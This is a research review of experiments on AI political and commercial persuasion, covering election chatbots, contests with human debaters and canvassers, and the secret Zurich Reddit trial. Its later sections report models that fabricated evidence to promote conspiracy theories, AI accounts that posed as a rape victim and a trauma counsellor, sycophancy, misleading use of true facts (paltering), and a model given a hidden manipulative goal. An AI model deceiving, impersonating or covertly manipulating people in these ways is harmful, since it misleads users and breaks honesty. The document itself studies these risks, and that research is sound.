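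The US conversations moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the model's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal. They were more effective when they dealt with policy instead of the candidate's personality, and when the participant had started out opposed. Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day:

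| Election | Candidate | Effect on share intending to vote for them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | +3.1 pp |
| United States | Donald Trump | +2.2 pp |
| Canada | Mark Carney | +8.4 pp |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | +9.8 pp |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | +9.5 pp |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | +6.3 pp |

Each figure compares people who talked to that candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. It therefore combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, and one chatbot alone would probably have a smaller effect. In the US, for instance, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the Harris chatbot.

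Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, found effects that reached double digits on the 0 to 100 scale. The effects in the US presidential race were much smaller, plausibly because almost every American already had a firm opinion of Trump. Earlier research on human persuasion, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

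The US chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2 to 3 points among supporters of the side they argued for. This is a small mobilisation effect, although changing people's opinions and getting them to act can have separate causes.

Both research teams contacted participants again a month later. In the UK, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or 3 to 4 points. In the US election experiment, about a third remained, or a point or less. Most of the change had gone, but some lasted, so participants had not just been giving polite answers on the day. Neither follow-up shows what would happen if a voter talked to chatbots from both sides, as might happen if both campaigns used them.

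### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. The chatbots had much larger effects, but the comparison is hardly fair, because people see advertisements in the middle of a busy campaign, while participants in the chatbot studies were paid to have a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested an advertisement and chatbots in the same survey, using seven models and a total of 19,145 participants across two experiments.

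In the first experiment, in August 2025, one group considered whether immigrants who are in the US illegally should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Some participants watched an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the policy. Others talked to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, and the control group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four, raised it by 18.8 points.

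On a second issue, the chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Because of a technical fault, the advertisement for this issue appeared as a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from their earlier study instead. The advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points in that study, which they adjusted to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is larger than either figure, but the size of the difference depends on the adjustment.

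The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and, again, Grok 4. It did not include an advertisement because the team judged that the older models had already proved more persuasive than one. The direct evidence that chatbots persuade people more than an advertisement does therefore comes from four models and one issue. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. The same team's earlier study, with Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models may well have become more persuasive.

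These effects look about twice as large as those in the UK study, but the two studies used different measures. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported a policy at all, so someone who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counted fully as a new supporter. The same move would add only a little to an average rating out of 100.

### Facts and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the instruction to use facts worked so well in the UK because the sheer number of facts persuades people. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that prompts which produced more claims also changed opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all the conditions in the study, the number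 of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

This doesn't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion. The team randomly assigned prompts but not numbers of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more serious or confident. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the prompts was 0.77, with a wide 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99.

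Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test by telling some of their models not to use facts or evidence. In Canada, intended votes for Poilievre rose by 2.5 points between the start and end of these conversations, compared with 7.2 points without the instruction. The instruction made no significant difference to intended votes for Carney or for either candidate in Poland.

Chen and colleagues reused the UK study's information prompt word for word and found no overall benefit. It helped some models slightly, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. Across both experiments, the prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models considerably less so. Newer models may already use plenty of facts when simply asked to persuade. That would explain why the prompt stopped helping, but not why it made some models less persuasive. Facts are probably one of the better ways for a model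 to persuade people, but asking a model for more of them doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

Many of the factual claims were also wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o with web search rate every claim for accuracy, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50 out of 100. The share was lower where the models were most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims scored above 50, compared with 78% under other prompts. This version was also about 13 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one.

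With the most persuasive combinations, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. That works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the first case and about one in the second.

This does not show that the false claims were what persuaded people. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts as it makes more claims and begin to use weaker material. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because it raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Experiments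 that set out to persuade people of falsehoods provide better evidence.

Errors do harm even if they are only a by-product. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle points out that democratic persuasion works properly only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A model that argues for one side doesn't meet this condition even if every claim is true, because it leaves out the case for other positions, just as an honest prosecutor could mislead a judge by presenting only the evidence for guilt.

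In the election experiments, most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This happened in all three countries and with different models, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in what the models "know". The training text might contain more errors on one side, or a model might have fewer good arguments for that side and make up for them with inaccurate claims. AI did the fact-checking, so a political bias in the checker could explain part of the difference, although Lin and colleagues validated its ratings.

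### The dispute over personalisation

Many people's worries about political persuasion go back to Cambridge Analytica, a company that became notorious over claims that it had aimed tailored messages at voters before the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. A chatbot could tailor its arguments to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Sandra Matz, Francesco Salvi and their colleagues as examples of research that emphasises the power of AI personalisation. But Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

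The UK study tried three methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The other two also used nine details, such as age, gender and party, either to train the model or to choose among its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point.

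Sample size probably explains part of the conflict. An otherwise identical experiment with a thirtieth as many participants would have a margin of error about five and a half times as wide, or more than a point in either direction. It could easily miss an effect of 0.43 points, so Argyle's result is compatible with Hackenburg's. Small experiments can also overestimate an effect by chance, and those with striking results tend to attract the most attention.

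The studies also compare different things. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model that had personal information with the same model without it. Salvi's experiment compared GPT-4 with human debaters, and a personalised model's large advantage over people does not show how much the personal information contributed. Matz's team matched messages to people's psychological profiles, which may be more useful for tailoring than age or party.

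Conversation might also make a profile less useful. A person who explains over seven turns why they oppose a new tax has already given the model the most useful information, and the model can respond to their reasons with or without a profile. People who receive a single message have no chance to explain their views first, so a profile should matter more there. Argyle's result counts somewhat against this idea, unless the study was too small to detect the benefit.

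The Polish election experiment tested a version of the chatbot without personalisation. Removing personalisation made no significant difference to how people intended to vote, but it made the chatbot less effective at raising the stated likelihood of voting among Trzaskowski's supporters. That smaller effect could be chance, because the study made so many comparisons, or personalisation might be better at motivating supporters than at converting opponents.

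Personalisation can only work if people respond differently to different arguments. The small effect in the UK suggests that a fact that persuades one voter tends to persuade others. Half a point could still decide a close election if a campaign reached enough people, but a campaign with limited resources would gain more from a better model or prompt than from personalisation.

### Attention outside paid surveys

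Even if all of these results are right, chatbots may not change many votes. A message can only persuade people who read it, and the experiments paid participants to do so. Real voters can close the window, and many have little interest in politics. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their findings, because the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best may also be the ones people are least willing to have.

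If a campaign persuaded one voter in a hundred to have such a conversation, an effect of 9.4 points among those voters would move the average opinion of the whole electorate by 0.09 points. About 0.04 points of that would remain a month later. The comparison with advertising also supports the sceptics. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary advertisement raised support for a policy by 13.5 points, while advertisements in real campaigns hardly affect how people vote. Opinions on college fees are no doubt easier to change than opinions on presidential candidates, but paying participants for their attention probably explains some of this gap, and it would inflate the chatbots' results as well.

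Campaigns already pay for attention, so they care about the cost of each voter they persuade, which is the cost of reaching a person divided by the chance of changing that person's mind. Chatbots are unlikely to beat advertisements on this measure unless campaigns find a cheap way to start conversations. On the college fees question, the chatbots converted about 1.5 times as many people as the advertisement did, so they would be cheaper if getting somebody through a conversation cost less than 1.5 times as much as getting them to watch the video. On the minimum wage, the limit would be 2.3 times, using the adjusted estimate. But the advertisement takes a minute at most, and the typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Few people are likely to give a campaign that much of their time for only twice what it costs to get them to watch the video.

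However, the election experiments may also understate the effect in one way. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and this may have made them warier than someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a tax proposal. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a warning about political bias cut a chatbot's persuasive effect by up to 28%.

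Such everyday conversations are the better reply to the sceptics, because hundreds of millions of people already choose to use ChatGPT, and whoever controls a chatbot does not need to buy its users' attention. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious actor who gained control of widely used AI systems could exploit people's reliance on them for mass persuasion. AISI says there is currently little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion with such systems. But a chatbot that people consult about politics could also influence them without anyone instructing it to.

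### Influence without instructions to persuade

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most of them then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Some versions of the model had instructions to maintain one view or the other, but not to persuade, and one had no instructions to take a side. The control group instead recorded their own thoughts on the subject, which accounts for the effect of simply thinking it over.

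The version assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points in that direction. The version assigned the opposite view moved them only 0.38 points the other way. The version without an assigned view also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", equivalent to nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

The model seemed to argue better for the side it leaned towards. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only 24% of those who disagreed, and it hedged or changed the subject more often. Participants still found the different versions about equally persuasive, so they were poor judges of how much a conversation had affected them.

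Frantzi and colleagues found sycophancy in 98% of conversations with the version of the model that had no assigned view. It was associated with a more pleasant conversation and a stronger sense of agreement, but not with a larger change of opinion. However, few conversations without sycophancy were available for comparison, and the experiment did not vary sycophancy deliberately. Still, a model that only echoed its users would not have moved them in one direction on average.

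The study covers one topic and one model, which has since been retired. There may also be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far, or participants may have been reluctant to express that view. A shift in one direction isn't necessarily bad, since people often change their minds when they learn more about a subject, and even a perfectly fair adviser would have some influence.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without first agreeing on the right answers. It uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. The organisers ask participants for their views before and after. If chatbots move opinions in the same direction as this process does, that is some reason to think the chatbots' influence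 is benign.

In one experiment, 4,088 people in the US each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Most participants discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and the design of chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. The models had no instructions to persuade, but 44% of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. Average opinions on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls, a pattern that did not appear in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others and gave GPT-5 particularly low ratings.

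This is only partly reassuring, because the match was a tendency across many questions, and a model could still push people the wrong way on a few important ones. Even when a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as a discussion among citizens, it may do so in a different way. Deliberative polls are also an imperfect standard, since somebody has to choose the briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that a model might sometimes do better than the poll. The polls also don't cover feminism, so they can't be used to determine whether GPT-4o's lean in the voice study was a bias or what an informed public would conclude.

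The chatbots also failed to reproduce one of the main benefits of deliberation. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but it barely changed after the conversations with chatbots. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chatbots were more sycophantic than fellow citizens with opposing views would be, but did not test this.

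## Contests between models and human persuaders

The experiments so far mostly compared people who talked to a model with people who did not. They show that a model can change opinions, but not whether a person could do it just as well. To test this, researchers have given models and human persuaders the same task.

### Early results

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites an early study by Hui Bai and others in which a model's messages changed attitudes on subjects such as smoking and gun control about as much as people's messages did. GPT-4 did better in live debates. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that in Francesco Salvi's experiment with 900 participants, GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% against human persuaders when it had personal information about the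 person it was trying to convince. This result is also reported as an 81% increase in the odds, which sounds larger but is equivalent if an even contest would give 50%.

The human persuaders in those studies typically earned nothing extra for succeeding, so they may not have tried very hard. Liu and colleagues paid human persuaders for success. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. As they worked, they chatted with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the paid humans. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 when arguing for the wrong one.

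Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mostly because people became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers. Human persuaders' influence did not decline in this way. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant lead over humans overall, although Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from the first experiment.

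Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including Salvi's and the quiz. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither was clearly more persuasive. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one contest. Five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single messages instead of conversations.

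When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, topic and format together, conversation seemed to give language models a considerable advantage over human persuaders. They warn that 12 estimates are too few for this kind of analysis, which also ranked the GPT-3 models above GPT-4. Their search ended in May 2025, so their finding of no difference between models and humans applies to an older generation of models.

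### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contest so far. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either a model or one of 295 human persuaders, without being told which. Kobi Hackenburg also led the UK study of 19 models.

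Three of the experiments covered ten UK policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age or legalise assisted suicide. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group talked to a model about a neutral topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and were told to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier UK study.

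| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary participants from Prolific | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | Came through four rounds of an online persuasion contest | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | About five practice conversations each | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; saw the issues a week ahead | 5.9 pp |

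To help the experts perform well, the researchers let them research the issues in advance and offered them bonuses of £1,000. They also paid the canvassers £140 an hour. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, but the models moved them by nearly twice as much. Replacing random laypeople with elite debaters closed a little under half of the gap between humans and models.

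### Speed and message length

The debaters then returned after coaching as a fifth class of persuader, but the models still beat them. They had previously received no feedback on how persuasive they were. The coaching tool let them review their results, practise against the AI that had beaten them, and see what it would have written at key moments.

Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed some of the models down to match the debaters in the first experiment, aiming for messages that averaged 51 words, each after a wait of about 92 seconds. The coached debaters tied with these models.

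Because the researchers imposed the limit themselves, the result is better evidence that factual claims cause persuasion than the earlier UK study's correlation between the two. The limit cut the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The limited models were rated nearly 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable they were and how well understood participants felt. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the difference between models and people was no longer significant.

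The limit changed both length and speed, so the test cannot separate their effects. A shorter message also has less room for examples and answers to objections, which may persuade people too. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage was more closely associated with words expressing total certainty, such as "completely", than with the number of words it wrote. Still, the simplest reading is that the models wrote more in the time than a coached debater, rather than arguing better line for line.

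Whether the limit makes the contest fairer depends on the question. For a campaign with a chatbot on its website, the full lead is the relevant figure, because the campaign has no reason to slow the chatbot down. But 51 words in 92 seconds is about 33 words a minute, and people talk several times faster. The software also prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. In a spoken argument, neither side can say 37 things quickly, so a model's advantage in volume could be much smaller.

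The psychologist Tom Stafford argues that persuasion by facts is "good news for human reasonableness", because it limits what anyone can be talked into (quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, 2026). This is good news only if the facts are right, and while some models in the contest were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, others were far less accurate.

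### A contest for donations

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders had to raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

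In the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence compared with the control group, and Claude raised it by 17.2 pence. The November revision reports a larger lead for Claude, 14.7 pence, and describes Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. By the June figures, Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger sums from those who did. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

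Real money is a better test than a rating, but the sums were very small. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. AppcoUK's record supports this objection. Its team had raised about £36.50 per donor, and asking for that much is different from asking people for part of a bonus they have just received.

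In September 2026, typically four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers gave participants another £1. The conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The changes in political opinion had also faded substantially by then, whether the persuader was a human or a model.

### Voice, presence and acquaintance

All of these contests took place in text between strangers, whereas canvassers normally talk to people in person. On a doorstep, they can use tone of voice and facial expression, and can notice when the other person is losing interest. The canvassers may therefore have been unable to use some of their skill when they had to type.

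There is some evidence against this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which good, non-judgemental listening made video conversations no more persuasive. Neither result comes from a contest with a model. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who spoke with a model, and could read a transcript as they went along, changed their views more than a control group did. The study had no human persuader for comparison, so it shows that models can persuade aloud, but not whether they would do so better than a canvasser.

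Knowing the persuader for a long time could matter more than voice. People take advice about a vaccine from a doctor they have known for years, or about money from a sister, partly because of who is giving it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the models' advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

### The Reddit trial

In one experiment outside the laboratory, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, from November 2024 to March 2025. They did not tell the users they were part of an experiment. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their view.

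The team's preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the accounts worked. Models drafted 16 replies to a post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the account published the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. Posts fell at random into three groups:

| Version | What the model had to work with | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
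| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, guessed from their past comments | 18% |
| Community style | The post, after training on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human baseline | Ordinary users' direct replies | 3% |

The team estimated that the personalised version did better than 99% of individual users and 98% of the forum's most successful users. But it did barely better than the generic version, which fits the small effect of personalisation in the UK study.

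According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts also claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. None of the posters had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before it went up. The team said the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

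Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared legal demands against the researchers. The university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The only account of the results is therefore a short summary the team wrote while the experiment was running.

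The trial's main attraction is its natural setting. Linch also gives it weight because the AI lied to people, as anyone who uses AI to manipulate people in earnest will do. But the trial is weak evidence that models argue better than people. The team assigned posts at random to the three AI versions but not to AI or human replies, so the human baseline is whatever ordinary users happened to write. Many of them may have dashed off a sentence, while each AI reply was picked as the best of 16. The baseline also doesn't show whether people who lied about their identity would have done as well as the AI.

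The measure has problems as well. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped more than half because they were later deleted. If posters were more likely to delete discussions that had annoyed them, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. That is still well above 3%, though the two figures count comments differently. A delta is also a public courtesy from someone who came to the forum asking for arguments, and it doesn't show how much they changed their mind or for how long.

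A more controlled test gave a lower ranking. Linch reports that OpenAI paid raters to compare GPT-4o's arguments with those of people on the same forum, and that the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. The raters knew nothing of invented life stories, but they judged how persuasive an argument looked rather than whether it persuaded them.

### "Superhuman persuasion"

In 2023, Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Some readers concluded from the June contest that this had happened. Clark (2026) used the word "Superpersuasion" in the headline of *Import AI 462* and called the results definitive. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the contest.

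Models can fairly be called superhuman at winning a typed argument with a stranger who has agreed to have one. On average, they beat debating champions and professional canvassers, who are about as strong a field as anyone could reasonably assemble. But most persuasion takes other forms. Linch also counts building relationships, holding attention and moving large audiences as persuasion, and would call a model superhuman only if it clearly surpassed the best people at such things, for example a great diplomat or comedian. By that standard, Linch guesses that current models fall somewhere between an average person and an average professional.

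Linch argues partly from how little AI persuasion is visible in the world, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) develops this argument. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% responded. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters texted. An hour is a demanding standard, since conversations in the June contest typically took 14 minutes, but the low response rate alone kept the chatbots from conversing with most voters.

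Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and still did worse than the polls had predicted, but an advertisement is not a conversation, and many other things affect an election. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has seen an anonymous AI account change a person's mind, but successful persuasion by such an account would be hard to notice. The Zurich accounts collected deltas for four months, and according to the researchers no user ever suggested that an AI was writing the comments.

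Cost estimates also suggest that chatbots fall short of superhuman persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites a calculation by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That would be a useful saving for a campaign, but at most about half the cost per voter.

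Lower costs could help a small charity or a defendant without a lawyer argue against a richer opponent, but they could just as easily help whoever can afford the best model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides have equally good models, influence could pass to the companies that supply them, because a company can decide which positions its model will argue for.

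## Experiments in which the model is told to mislead or manipulate

In the political experiments and the contests with human persuaders, researchers mostly told the models to win an argument, and the false claims seemed to be a by-product. Other researchers have told a model to deceive people, pressure them emotionally or serve a hidden aim, and then measured how much people's beliefs and choices changed.

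### Promoting conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that talking to a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the model might have succeeded because it was persuasive rather than because it was right. To test this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 US adults.

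Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The team kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the four experiments, both models were allowed to invent evidence. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

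One participant began a conversation with GPT-4o 49% sure that the government was using chemtrails (chemicals that aircraft supposedly release on purpose) to control behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and fabricated evidence for it. The participant wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power" and ended the conversation 99% sure that the theory was true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost nothing. On average, it raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and had similar results, with belief rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9 points. The safeguards rarely stopped the ordinary model,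 which tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

Debunking produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. Promotion seems to have persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

Participants in these two experiments preferred the misleading model. In the first, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking model, and found it more informative and less adversarial. They considered the two models about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more in the misleading model's group. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading model may have seemed less adversarial because participants had picked theories they half believed, so it affirmed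 their judgement while the debunking model challenged it. However, in their pooled analysis of all four experiments, the debunking model received slightly higher ratings, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

Before leaving, the misled participants learned that the model might have used false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%. A thorough correction can therefore undo a false belief that is a few minutes old. Outside an experiment, a correction would usually come later, if at all, and from somebody who had not seen the conversation.

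The team also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade. Those who trusted AI more shifted further in both directions, and frequent users of AI shifted less. Age, religiosity and political views were not reliably related to the size of the shift.

### An instruction to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments while still trying to persuade. When it promoted a theory, 5.9% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment. Promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0.

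The model did not try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did try, it was 64% as effective as the model in the second experiment. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the model's failure to follow its instructions, but by their figures, the weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

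This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, because the team recruited participants separately for each experiment and did not preregister the third. But the effect of promotion fell by almost two thirds while the effect of debunking barely changed, which would be unlikely if the instruction had no effect.

Even with the instruction, the model could still mislead people with true statements. Most of the claims it made for conspiracy theories were accurate even without the instruction. In the most accurate quarter of conversations from the second experiment, belief still rose by 11.5 points, about the same as the average. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side so that they imply a false connection. Psychologists call this paltering, and checking each claim separately will not catch it.

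### Later models and public posts

The fourth experiment tested four more advanced models with their ordinary safeguards. They again had permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to promote a theory:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
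| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and sometimes it declined, so a capable model can resist such instructions. The other three models mostly followed them. Those three also had larger effects than GPT-4o in both directions, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much per conversation. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and had the largest effect, so lying more did not obviously make a model more persuasive, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

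Costello and colleagues also wanted to know whether people would spread what they had come to believe. They couldn't ethically get anyone to publish conspiracy theories, so they asked participants to write an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and to rate how likely they were to share it. Five language models then scored each post for or against the theory.

Debunking had a much larger effect than promotion on what participants would post. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When the models were told to promote the theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by 8.8 points after talking to Claude and 8.5 points after talking to Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. It fell by 20.8 points after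 talking to GPT-5.2. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed what people would post about three times as much as promotion did.

The difference cannot come from belief alone, because debunking also reduced people's willingness to post in support of a theory when it had not changed their minds. People may worry that sharing something false will hurt their reputation, and a conversation that raises doubts would strengthen that worry. The result is reassuring about social media but less so about private decisions, because someone can refuse a vaccine over a conspiracy theory without posting about it.

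### A hidden goal, with and without manipulative cues

Experiments on conspiracy theories test whether a model can mislead people about facts. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a wider range of manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. The model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to prefer the risky fund.

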